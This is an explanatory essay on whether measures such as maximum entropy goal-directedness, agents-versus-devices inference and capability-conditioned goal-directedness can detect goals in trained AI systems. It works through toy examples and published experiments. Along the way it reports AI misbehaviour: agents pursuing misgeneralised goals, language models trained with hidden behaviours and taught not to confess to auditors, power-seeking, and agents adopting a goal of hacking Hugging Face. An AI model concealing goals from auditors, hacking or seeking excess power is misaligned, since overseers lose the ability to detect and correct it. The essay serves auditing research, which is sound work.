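# Can physics-inspired measures of agency detect goal-directedness in trained AI systems?

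## What a measure of goal-directedness would have to detect

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system organises its behaviour around bringing about some outcome. A mouse that runs to the cheese wherever the cheese is has a lot of it, and a stone rolling downhill has, on most accounts, none. Philosophers and biologists have long argued about what separates the two. AI researchers have tried to measure the difference, and some of their proposed measures come from physics and information theory: empowerment (how much a system's actions can shape its later states), entropy production (how irreversible its behaviour is) and free energy (how well we can describe the system as predicting the world and acting to make its predictions come true). It is far from clear that any of these measures detects goals, since a high value might equally reflect skill, power or mere motion.

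### Goals that nobody specified

Developers train a modern AI system by having an algorithm adjust the parameters of a neural network until the network's behaviour scores well. They do not write goals into it directly. In reinforcement learning the score is a reward, a number that the system receives as it acts. The trained system can pursue something other than what the reward was for. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a video game called CoinRun, in which the agent starts at the left, dodges obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the coin was moved elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the right-hand end.

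At least three goals fit what the agent did in training: reach the coin, reach the wall, or go right. To separate the last two, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent continued through it in all 114 cases. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates how good a situation is, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, so a single training run had left two parts of the system with different proxies for the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, but choosing that fix requires already suspecting which goals the training failed to distinguish.

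Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists it as one way a model can become misaligned, that is, acquire goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. According to a lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), if the training situations do not distinguish the intended goal from a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Such goals can still be consistent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to fetch objects of a given colour and shape from mazes, then offered them pairs of objects and recorded which they fetched. A single score for each object predicted which of the two an agent chose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs, although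 training had not fixed those preferences. Preferences from a first stage of training also survived a second stage with a different target.

An experimenter can list the objects in a maze that an agent might be pursuing, but there is no such list of possible goals for a deployed system. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a content recommender suspected of trying to influence its users' preferences, without any clear idea in which direction. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard such a search can be. The researchers planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, in each of 56 language models, trained the models not to confess, and had another language model investigate them. Using ordinary chat, with ten guesses per run, the investigator identified the planted behaviour in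 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. Some of these behaviours are more like habits than goals, but an auditor looking for an unknown goal is in much the same position, and also doesn't know whether there is one to find. A measure that detected the presence of a goal would tell the auditor whether there is one, even if it didn't identify the goal.

### Having a goal, being capable, holding power, seeking power

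The CoinRun agent is a reasonable example of a system with a goal. Its jumps and detours make sense as ways of reaching the right end of the level, and it finds new ones when the level changes.

A system's capability is what it can achieve when it tries, whether or not it does. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) asked language models to estimate the height of a block from noisy measurements. Most did reasonably well when this was the whole task. When the estimate was one step in building the tallest possible tower, the same models did much worse, often because they stopped measuring too soon. They still had the ability to estimate heights but did not fully use it.

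*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money confers power, and a physically restrained person has little. An agent can have power without having sought it, like an heir who leaves a fortune in the bank. Seeking power depends on which actions the agent chooses, and the paper counts an action as power-seeking if it leads to states in which the agent has more power. The worrying cases are those in which the agent gains more power than its task requires. The paper uses an example from Marvin Minsky, who imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computers to prove a theorem.

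Each of these properties can occur without the others. A prisoner planning an escape has a goal but hardly any power, while an heir may have power but no particular plans. Behaviour can also look like an attempt to gain power when it isn't. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest. The agent had simply learnt to go after keys, and although this looked like stockpiling, it gained no power from the surplus keys because they opened nothing.

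### States, policies, entropy and information

A state is the situation a system is in, an action is something it can do there, and a policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model move through a grid of squares. The state was the square it occupied, and the actions were up, down, left and right. To find the policy, they ran the model repeatedly on the same grid and counted how often it chose each action.

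Entropy is the average uncertainty of a random quantity. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p, the entropy is H = −Σ p log p, measured in bits for a base-2 logarithm and in nats for a natural logarithm. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads with probability 0.8 is easier to predict and has an entropy of 0.72 bits, or 0.50 nats. A coin with two heads has zero entropy. A choice among three equally likely actions has 1.58 bits.

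Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Suppose someone sets a light switch to up or down with equal probability, but a loose wire means the lamp responds correctly only four times out of five. An observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp before looking at the switch and 0.72 bits after, so the mutual information is 0.28 bits. It would be 1 bit if the wiring were sound and 0 if the wire were cut. It would also be 0 if the person left the switch up all day, even with the same wiring, because the observer would learn nothing new by looking at the switch. Mutual information therefore depends on how the person uses the switch as well as on what the switch can do, and it doesn't show whether anyone wanted the light on.

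Here, a measure counts as physics-inspired if it is built only from the probabilities of states, actions and the transitions between them, using formulas from thermodynamics, statistical mechanics or information theory. In *Agency in Physics*, Rovelli (2020) describes agency itself in these terms. On this account, an agent that picks one of N alternatives generates log₂ N bits of information, and it cannot do so without an increase in entropy. Such measures are attractive because they don't require anyone to specify a goal in advance, and the same formula applies to a bacterium, a robot or a piece of software. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) similarly classifies both natural and artificial systems by how far their processing of inputs depends on their own earlier states and outputs. It offers the result as a necessary,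 but possibly not sufficient, condition for agency. Because formulas of this kind don't refer to goals, anyone using them has to show that goals affect the probabilities in a way that little else does.

### A corridor and a ring

Two toy systems are small enough to work out every measure by hand.

The first is a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from the left, with a wall at each end. The available actions are left, stay and right. In every cell the walker steps right with probability 0.8 and left with probability 0.2, and it never takes the stay action. A step into a wall leaves it in place, so in cell 5 it remains there with probability 0.8 and moves back to cell 4 with probability 0.2. Wherever it starts, it drifts towards the right-hand end, and in the long run it spends about three-quarters of its time in cell 5.

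The ring has three cells, A, B and C, arranged clockwise. At each step, the walker moves clockwise with probability 0.8 and counterclockwise with probability 0.2. It spends a third of its time in each cell and keeps circling indefinitely, completing a net clockwise lap every five steps on average.

The two walkers follow nearly the same rule in different surroundings, but the corridor walker looks as if it wants the right-hand end, whereas the ring walker never arrives anywhere and so seems to have no goal. Neither impression is reliable. The corridor could contain an agent that is trying to reach cell 5 and slips one step in five, or a speck of dust in a draught, and the probabilities would be identical. In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues call the difference adaptation. They argue that goal-directed agents do things for reasons, so their behaviour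 changes when its consequences change. In their example, Mr Jones waters his lawn because watering makes it green, and he would probably stop if the grass no longer needed water. Likewise, an agent in the corridor would turn round if its prize moved to cell 1, but the dust would not. Any formula that uses only the statistics of the undisturbed corridor must therefore give the agent and the dust the same score.

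### Four tests

Any proposed measure should separate goal-seekers from passive objects and random movers. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) shows how a measure might do this. It compares two explanations of a path through a grid. In one, an "agent" heads for one of four coloured balloons, with occasional mistakes. In the other, a "device" reacts only to its last move and what is in front of it. The method classified a direct run to a balloon as the path of an agent. It classified twenty-five steps of running in circles, a path much like the ring, as that of a device, by odds of more than a hundred million to one. Both explanations predicted a hundred random steps badly, and the method only mildly favoured the device, at 92%. The result for circling depends on the list of goals, which did not include going in circles.

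A measure of goal-directedness would have to separate goals from capability. Arghal and colleagues found that their language model chose fewer optimal moves as the grids grew larger and more crowded with walls. A measure based only on performance would score this as weaker goal-directedness, though the simpler explanation is that those grids are harder. But in an easy grid containing a key with no door to open, the model reached its target 98.9% of the time but picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Because these errors had such a consistent direction, they look more like attraction to the key than incompetence.

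A measure's verdict should also survive a change of description, but the literature gives reasons to doubt that it can. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every judgement about agency depends on choices the system itself doesn't settle, such as where to draw its boundary, which variables to track and which goals count as meaningful. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° perfectly fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°". Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) scores how much better than chance a supposed goal predicts a system's actions, and MacDermott and colleagues concede that any deterministic policy can get the maximum score if the supposed goal is to perform those actions. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that no objective measure is possible, partly because nobody can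 say whether a mouse is after this cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. It is probably unreasonable to require that a verdict survive every redescription. But an observer of the ring who records only whether the walker is in cell A can no longer tell which way it circulates, and if such an ordinary simplification reverses a measure's verdict, the verdict depends partly on the observer.

Finally, the measure must be computable for a large trained model. Even in the balloon grid, a device that reacts to six kinds of cell and four possible last moves can follow any of about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. Orseau and colleagues could sum over these with a formula, but when Langosco and colleagues applied the same comparison to misgeneralising agents in a small grid, they warned that it quickly becomes intractable in large and complex environments. Language makes estimation harder because different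 texts can describe the same state. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) points out that the usual method of estimating probabilities by counting treats "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as two states. An agent that browses the web or writes code may never see exactly the same text twice, so there would be no repeated observations to count.

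## Goals as the best prediction of behaviour

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how well a supposed goal predicts a system's behaviour. For example, the better we can predict which way a mouse will run by supposing that it wants cheese, the higher the mouse scores for that goal. MEG builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), which argues that a system has beliefs and desires if others can reliably predict its behaviour by supposing that it has them, and that having them involves nothing more.

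### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. In the physical stance, the observer applies the laws of physics to what the system is made of. In the design stance, the observer assumes that the system will work as its designers intended, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without opening it up. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent. They work out what the system ought to believe, given what it has encountered, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

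To show how well the intentional stance can predict behaviour, Dennett imagines a contest between a human and a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle. They watch Mrs Gardner learn by phone that her husband is bringing the boss to dinner and ask him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same after an immense calculation, and can't see how the human managed it without one. For Dennett, the human has found a real pattern, which would exist whether or not anybody looked for it. Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is a matter of fact.

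The intentional stance can be applied to almost anything. One could explain why a lectern stays still by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett rules the lectern out because everyone already knew it would stay still, so the belief and desire add no predictive power. A measure based on the stance therefore has to compare predictions made using the goal with those an observer could make without it, and the result depends heavily on what the observer is allowed to know.

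People readily take the intentional stance towards AI agents. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. It also cites an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, after another AI agent supplied it. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that the stance is much less reliable for language models than for animals. We know a dog's desires well enough to infer its beliefs from its actions. We know neither the desires nor the beliefs of a language model, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. In ordinary conversation, we can also observe few actions besides what the model says.

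### From a utility function to a score

MacDermott and colleagues express the supposed goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a small grid, and cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and then moves left or right. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it has a utility of −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, its expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

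A utility function alone doesn't predict behaviour, because agents with the same goal can differ in skill. MEG therefore covers every attainable level of expected utility, here from −1 to +1. For each level, it uses the policy with the highest entropy, which is the most random policy that attains exactly that level. This leaves out any regularity unrelated to the goal. For instance, a mouse could average 0.6 by always getting the cheese when it is on the right and getting it 60% of the time when it is on the left, but that policy includes a preference for the right that is unrelated to the cheese. The maximum entropy policy for 0.6 goes towards the cheese 80% of the time on both sides.

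For a single decision, all these policies have one form, which physicists know as the Boltzmann distribution. The probability of an action a depends on its expected utility U(a):

π_β(a) = exp(β U(a)) / Σ_b exp(β U(b))

The sum runs over all available actions b, and β is the rationality parameter. When β is 0, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the best action becomes more likely, and when β is negative, worse actions are more likely than better ones. For the mouse, the probability of going towards the cheese is e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β = ln 2.

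The score compares the best of these policies with uniform guessing:

MEG = max over β of the average of [log π_β(a) − log(1/n)]

Here n is the number of available actions, and the average is over the system's actual actions. A prediction's score is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual action, so a perfect prediction scores 0 and worse ones score below 0. For the mouse, the best prediction scores 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50 on average, while a uniform guess scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of 0.69 nats, because with infinite β the prediction is perfect.

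At 0.19 nats a move, the evidence from twenty independent moves would typically favour the cheese hypothesis over random movement by about 47 to 1.

In a task with many steps, the scores for each step are added together, and the value of an action includes what it makes possible later. The algorithm works backwards from the last step to find the policy for a given β, then compares that policy's expected utility with the system's. It raises β if the system's is higher and lowers it if not. For a known utility function, the total score has only one peak as β varies, so the search cannot stop at a lower one.

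### Three properties, unknown goals and means to an end

MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of the measure. First, multiplying a utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant to it, leaves the score unchanged. This matters because the units of utility are arbitrary. If we fixed β at 1, the prediction for the mouse that always gets the cheese would score −0.13, but doubling the utilities would raise this to −0.018, even though the mouse's behaviour is the same. The invariance extends to negative numbers, so a mouse that avoids the cheese with probability 0.8 also scores 0.19. The researchers mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

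The score is zero for a system that acts uniformly at random, and it reaches its maximum when the system always takes the uniquely best (or uniquely worst) action. That maximum is the sum of log n over all decisions, where n is the number of available actions. A choice between two directions can yield at most 0.69 nats and a choice among four at most 1.39, so scores from tasks of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

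Thirdly, a system scores zero for any goal that its actions cannot affect.

An auditor often won't know which utility function to try, so MEG can take the highest score over a class of them, such as every function of some chosen target variables. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively only three functions to consider, which assign higher utility to getting it, higher utility to missing it, or equal utility to both. For larger problems, the researchers represent the utility function as a neural network and adjust it along with β. This search can stop short of the highest score, so in general it gives only a lower bound. If a system takes instructions, the target variables have to include the instruction, or a system that obeys changing instructions will appear to have no goal.

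A further theorem concerns pseudo-terminal goals. If a system's actions can affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate state, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the distant outcome. For example, if today's actions affect next week only through tomorrow, an agent with plans for next week will also appear to have goals for tomorrow. An auditor can therefore look for signs of a goal without following the agent into the far future. But the auditor can't tell from a high score alone whether the agent wants that state for its own sake or as a means to something else.

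### Cliffs and wind

The experiments used CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts at the top left and tries to reach the top right without stepping onto the cliff that runs along the top row between the two corners. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it up one extra square. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

MacDermott and colleagues first made an optimal policy increasingly random. The fully optimal policy scored 37.8 nats for the true reward, but the score fell to 2.4 when 10% of its choices were random and to 0.20 at 50%. With an unknown utility function, the scores were 26.1 at 10% and 2.9 at 50%. Both measures approached zero as the randomness increased further. Scores should fall as a policy becomes more random, but the drop from 37.8 to 2.4 is very steep. The likely reason is that a Boltzmann agent rarely makes its worst mistakes,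 whereas these policies were as likely to step off the cliff as to take a harmless detour. A system that does the right thing most of the time can therefore score low if its errors are improbable under the model of behaviour.

In the other experiment, every policy was optimal, but the goal region grew from one square to four. Scores for the true reward went from 37.8 to 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. The more policies there are that do well on a goal, the less doing well says about whether the agent was aiming for it. With an unknown utility function, the scores stayed between 32.1 and 35.4, because the optimal policy always made for the nearest part of the goal region and so looked like the pursuit of a narrower goal. (For the one-square goal, the unknown-utility score was lower than the known one, 34.3 against 37.8, which would be impossible if the search had found the best function.)

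Each of these agents pursued its reward optimally, yet their scores for it differed by more than a factor of two. The score depends on how likely a random mover is to succeed, as well as on how the agent behaves. It also depends on skill. Considering every value of β allows for less skilled agents, but they still score lower than more skilled ones with the same goal. Separating skill from goal-directedness requires an independent estimate of what the system can do, which is the approach of capability-conditioned goal-directedness.

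### Choosing the variables and the situations

MacDermott and colleagues consider it uninformative to score a language model on the text it outputs, because any deterministic policy can get the maximum score for performing its own actions. A flexible enough utility function could favour whatever the model writes. The target has to be an effect of the text, such as whether a program runs or what a user decides to buy.

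The opposite mistake is to leave out a variable that matters. In one of the grids that Arghal and colleagues gave to a language model, two equally short paths led to the exit, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. If the exit is the only target, MEG can't detect this preference, because both paths reach the exit equally well. If we add the key as a target and treat the route as a single choice between two paths, MEG is 0.06 nats. That is small, but it comes entirely from the key, which an auditor might not think to include. A low score may therefore simply mean that the auditor didn't test the right variables.

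Measuring MEG also requires running other policies in the system's environment and recording what happens, so a log of the system's past behaviour is not enough. This is easy in a small grid but probably very hard for an agent that sends emails to real people. Even in a simulation, the calculation may be intractable when there are many variables.

The score covers only the situations the system encounters. If two policies differ only in their first move, but that move takes them into different regions where they spend the rest of their time, their scores can differ by any amount. This limit is a problem for detecting misaligned goals. In CoinRun, for example, no score from the training levels could distinguish an agent whose goal is the coin from one whose goal is to reach the right-hand end.

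### A ball on a slope

A ball sits on a bumpy slope that somebody keeps jolting. Each jolt moves it one step down with probability 0.8 or one step up with probability 0.2. If moving down is worth +1 and moving up −1, the arithmetic is the same as for the mouse, and the ball scores 0.19 nats for the goal of being at the bottom. Without the jolts, it would always roll down and score the full 0.69 nats.

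The walker in the five-cell corridor moves with the same probabilities but has a third option, staying put, which it never takes. For one step from the middle cell, with the cell's number as its utility, the walker scores 0.29 nats. The score is the same whether the walker is an agent or a speck of dust. If the utility can be any function of the cell, the score approaches 0.60, because staying in the middle cell can then be given a much lower utility than moving to either side.

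The ball does well because it is compared only with uniform guessing, and hardly anything in nature moves uniformly at random. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau and colleagues, 2018), which classified paths through a grid, sets a harder test. It gives equal prior probability to agents, which pursue goals, and devices, which only react to inputs. Each kind is a weighted mixture of many specific hypotheses. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent, based on how well each mixture predicted the system's behaviour. In the idealised version, a hypothesis that takes ℓ bits to describe gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight.

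For the jolted ball, the rule "step downhill four times in five" predicts exactly as well as "wants to reach the bottom but often slips", so the choice between them depends on which is simpler. Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a similarly close case, since "heat when cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally short. A more detailed record of the ball's motion would favour the mechanical description, just as Newton's laws explain why a falling stone traces a parabola and wanting to reach the ground does not. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* likewise uses a rock sliding down a slope as its example of where the physical stance works best. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is the opposite case. It can play well by reacting to the board, without looking ahead, but its mechanical description is an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants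 to win at Go" is very short.

The results from the grid depend heavily on the two sets of hypotheses. One path turned whenever it met a wall. A simple rule for turning explained this path far better than a search for any of the four balloons, although an observer might say that the walker wanted to avoid walls. Another path took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, but the odds still favoured an agent by nearly 100,000 to 1 because the balloon was so hard to reach. A third path headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. When agents had to keep a single goal, the device explanation was strongly favoured. When the researchers allowed occasional changes of goal, the agent explanation was favoured by an even wider margin.

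There is also no neutral set of devices to use. A set of every possible program includes programs that plan towards goals, so any agent can also be described as a device, with a limited increase in program length. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run. They accept that whether a system counts as an agent then depends on the observer's knowledge and computing power, and they call their definition of agency relative.

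### Changing what actions lead to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues against defining agents only by what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is ideally suited to stopping the flow of water, but it wouldn't change if someone widened the pipe. A company that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. This is the same adaptation as in the example of Mr Jones's lawn, and Kenton and colleagues use it to define an agent as a system that would choose differently if its choices had different effects.

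In Kenton and colleagues' version of the mouse example, the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. To test the mouse, an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, gives the mouse enough trials to find out, and checks whether it now heads left. Making the mouse slip three times out of four should also reverse its choice. An algorithm combines the results of such interventions on every variable. It labels a variable a decision if its rule adapts to the interventions, and a utility if decisions adapt to interventions on it even when it can no longer affect anything downstream. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the algorithm recovers the correct diagram of which agent makes each decision and which outcome the decision is meant to achieve.

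The ball responds only to the ground beneath it, even when it appears to adapt by rolling the other way after we reverse the slope. Suppose a lift at the bottom carried everything up to a higher hill. An agent that wanted to be low down would learn to avoid the lift, but the ball would keep rolling into it. The ball and the mouse have the same MEG score in their original surroundings, and we need an intervention like this to tell them apart.

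The test has awkward consequences for trained AI systems. A thermostat wired to a cooler instead of a heater would keep cooling the room, so it isn't an agent, although the thermostat together with its designers is. By the same reasoning, Kenton and colleagues count the reinforcement learning process as an agent but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy stops changing when training ends. Language models also have fixed parameters after training, but MacDermott and colleagues point out in their post on agency that a prompt can teach them new things. A model that reads about a change and alters its plans in response has adapted in the relevant sense.

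*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds its own account of agency on the causal definition. MacDermott and colleagues also started from that definition, but they object to its algorithm for finding agents. The algorithm needs someone to label certain variables as mechanisms, meaning the rules by which other variables behave. In the mouse example, it finds an agent when the model includes such variables and none when the model omits them, although both models describe the same mouse. It also gives only a yes-or-no answer, and they regard it as more a theoretical procedure than a practical one. They concede that MEG may not carry over to new situations, and they suggest calculating it under interventions as future work. Combining MEG with interventions looks like the most promising remedy for both the ball and CoinRun.

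Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, check whether a system's internal states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs about hidden facts, where the beliefs are updated correctly and the system's actions are optimal given those beliefs and a goal. This approach doesn't compare predictions, and it is stricter because the interpretation has to fit the system's internal states as well as its behaviour.

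### Can goal-directedness be objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that it cannot, and much of their case consists of variations on the mouse example. Each is worth testing separately against the definition of MEG.

In the first example, the grid contains no cheese. Every policy is equally good at obtaining it, so wandering is indistinguishable from optimal behaviour, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. This doesn't follow from the formula. When all policies have the same expected utility, the one with the highest entropy is the uniform policy, and every mouse scores exactly zero. They reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest score available, so all behaviours remain equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That is true, but only in the sense that none of the behaviours provides evidence of goal-directedness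 towards the cheese. The example does reveal a limitation, because a mouse that searches the grid methodically for missing cheese also scores zero. To detect the search, we would have to choose a different target, such as the proportion of squares the mouse visits.

If a stone replaces the mouse and has only one possible action, it scores log 1 − log 1 = 0, as it should, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that MEG may already handle this case. But the score depends on what counts as an option. If we list left, right and stay because someone could push the stone, then a stone that always stays put scores 0.41 nats for avoiding the cheese, since it reliably takes one of the two actions that miss it. If the supposed goal is to stay put, it scores the maximum of 1.10 nats. Dennett's lectern raises the same problem, and MEG avoids it only if whoever lists the options chooses them sensibly.

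In the third case, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. All policies again have the same expected utility, so the definition gives zero. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt whether the theorem about goals that a system cannot affect still applies, because the mouse's choices could lead to different states with the same utility, but the zero follows from the definition without the theorem. If the target is instead the side from which the mouse enters, a mouse that always goes left will score 0.69. The two scores don't conflict, because they concern different outcomes.

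The problem of granularity, such as whether the mouse wants this cheese or just an end to hunger, is harder to solve. In a grid where reaching one of these goals always means reaching the other, both get the same score. An experimenter can separate any two goals by, say, replacing the cheese with a nut, but there will always be further distinctions to test. MEG can compare the goals that somebody has thought to distinguish, in situations where the mouse can reach one without the other, but it can't establish that the best of them is the mouse's real goal in every detail. This would probably not trouble Dennett, because on his view there may be no further fact about which of two equally predictive interpretations is correct.

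Finally, two mice might each observe the other's choice while making their own. The diagram of influences then contains a loop, and MEG requires one without loops. Rajcic and Søgaard add that methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Dividing time finely enough removes part of the problem, since each mouse can only react to what the other has already done. We can also hold one mouse's policy fixed and treat it as part of the other's surroundings. In practice, though, calculating MEG still means trying out alternative policies for one mouse, and the result depends on whether the other would adjust to them. The same would be true of a language model agent that negotiates with people.

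Rajcic and Søgaard are no more hopeful about looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learnt. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about large models, because researchers usually examine the activity that an input produces in those models, not the weights. Arghal and colleagues used such activity in their language model to recover a coarse map of the grid, including roughly where the model and the exit were. However, a model can represent the exit's location without having the goal of reaching it.

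Rajcic and Søgaard argue more generally that if having a goal just means that a goal-based description is useful, and several such descriptions can be useful at once, then a measurement shows only how a system relates to the framework used to observe it. MacDermott and colleagues largely agree, since they present MEG as measuring the evidence provided by a chosen set of variables. But two observers who choose the same options, target variables and situations must get the same score, so the score is not a matter of opinion even though it depends on those choices. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly replies that the measure's interpretation is explicit, and that the measure shows that some goal fits the behaviour well but does not establish that this goal is the agent's own.

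Rajcic and Søgaard would accept such measures as practical tools if users state the assumptions and keep to suitable settings. They propose instead to observe how agents behave in realistic simulations, without attributing goals to them. They acknowledge the objection that people keep finding new uses for AI agents, so current simulations may not resemble the conditions agents will face later. MEG has the same weakness, because it also depends on the situations in which someone observes the system.

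## Goals as the use a model makes of its abilities

A system that fails at a task may lack the ability or may not be trying very hard. Either way, its MEG score for the goal is low, and the failure can look the same. A teacher can often tell whether ability or effort explains a poor essay by recalling the pupil's other work. If the pupil has argued well and written clearly before, ability probably isn't the problem.

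Everitt and colleagues apply the same idea to language models. They measure a model's abilities on the separate parts of a task, work out how well it would do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully, and compare this with its actual performance. The result is the model's capability-conditioned goal-directedness.

### The definition and an example

The score, GD, is a ratio:

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_π*] − E[R_π₀])

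R is the return, the total reward a system collects in the task, and E[R] is its average. The system follows the policy π, while π₀ chooses actions uniformly at random. The maximum is over every policy π* open to a system with the same relevant abilities. A score of 1 means the system makes full use of its abilities, 0 means it performs at chance, and a negative score means it does worse. A score above 1 means the experimenters underestimated what it can do. A system can fail the task and still score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

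Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of three blocks, which are 9, 8 and 7 cm high. The possible towers are 17, 16 and 15 cm high, so choosing blocks at random gives an average of 16 cm. The model can measure the blocks, but the readings are noisy. When its only task is to estimate a block's height, its estimate is 0.6 cm too high half the time and 0.6 cm too low the other half. With these errors, it would choose the wrong pair only if it underestimated the 8 cm block and overestimated the 7 cm one. That would happen a quarter of the time and give a 16 cm tower, so if the model fully used its ability to estimate heights, its towers would average 16.75 cm.

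In the full task, however, the model takes fewer readings, and its estimates are off by 1.2 cm. There are eight equally likely combinations of errors. Five lead to the 17 cm tower, two to the 16 cm tower and one to the 15 cm tower, for an average of 16.5. The score is therefore (16.5 − 16) / (16.75 − 16) = 0.67. Two other models could build equally tall towers and get quite different scores:

| Error when only estimating heights | Average tower with full use of ability | Actual average tower | GD |
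|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 cm | 16.5 cm | 0.50 |
| 0.6 cm | 16.75 cm | 16.5 cm | 0.67 |
| 1.2 cm | 16.5 cm | 16.5 cm | 1.00 |

Everitt and colleagues do this calculation by simulation. They first record the errors a model makes when it only estimates heights. They then add randomly chosen errors from this record to the true heights of the blocks and note which pair would look tallest, repeating this step 10,000 times.

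The score depends on evidence from outside the task, so it can differ between systems that behave identically in the task. For example, suppose the walker in the five-cell corridor starts in the middle and takes one step, and the return is the number of the cell it reaches. The walker averages 3.6, and a random mover averages 3. If the walker is an agent that could step right every time, full use of its abilities would give 4, so it scores 0.6. If it is a speck of dust in a draught, 3.6 is all it can achieve, so it scores a perfect 1. The definition is meant for systems that can take on different tasks, which excludes dust, but it can't be used to find out whether something is an agent.

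### Eight models and a pile of blocks

The experiments used four tasks, each with three, four or five blocks. Information Gathering is the task in the example, with blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In Cognitive Effort, the model knows the heights and only has to say how to divide all the blocks into two towers so that the shorter tower is as tall as possible. Five blocks can be divided in just 15 ways. Separate subtasks test whether the model can list the possibilities, work out the heights and pick the best. In Plan and Execute, the model must also build the towers, while the environment replaces one action in five with a random one and adds distracting Wikipedia passages to a fifth of its replies. The Combined task also hides the heights, so the model must measure, plan and build.

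In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, all now old: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Several made full use of their abilities in the Cognitive Effort task, but none clearly did in the Information Gathering or Combined tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall was small enough that it could be due to chance.

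Every model took significantly fewer readings per block when estimating heights was only one step of a larger task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of the five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking any. In a run of Information Gathering, however, the same model measured the two tallest-looking blocks four times each and the others once, and built the best possible tower.

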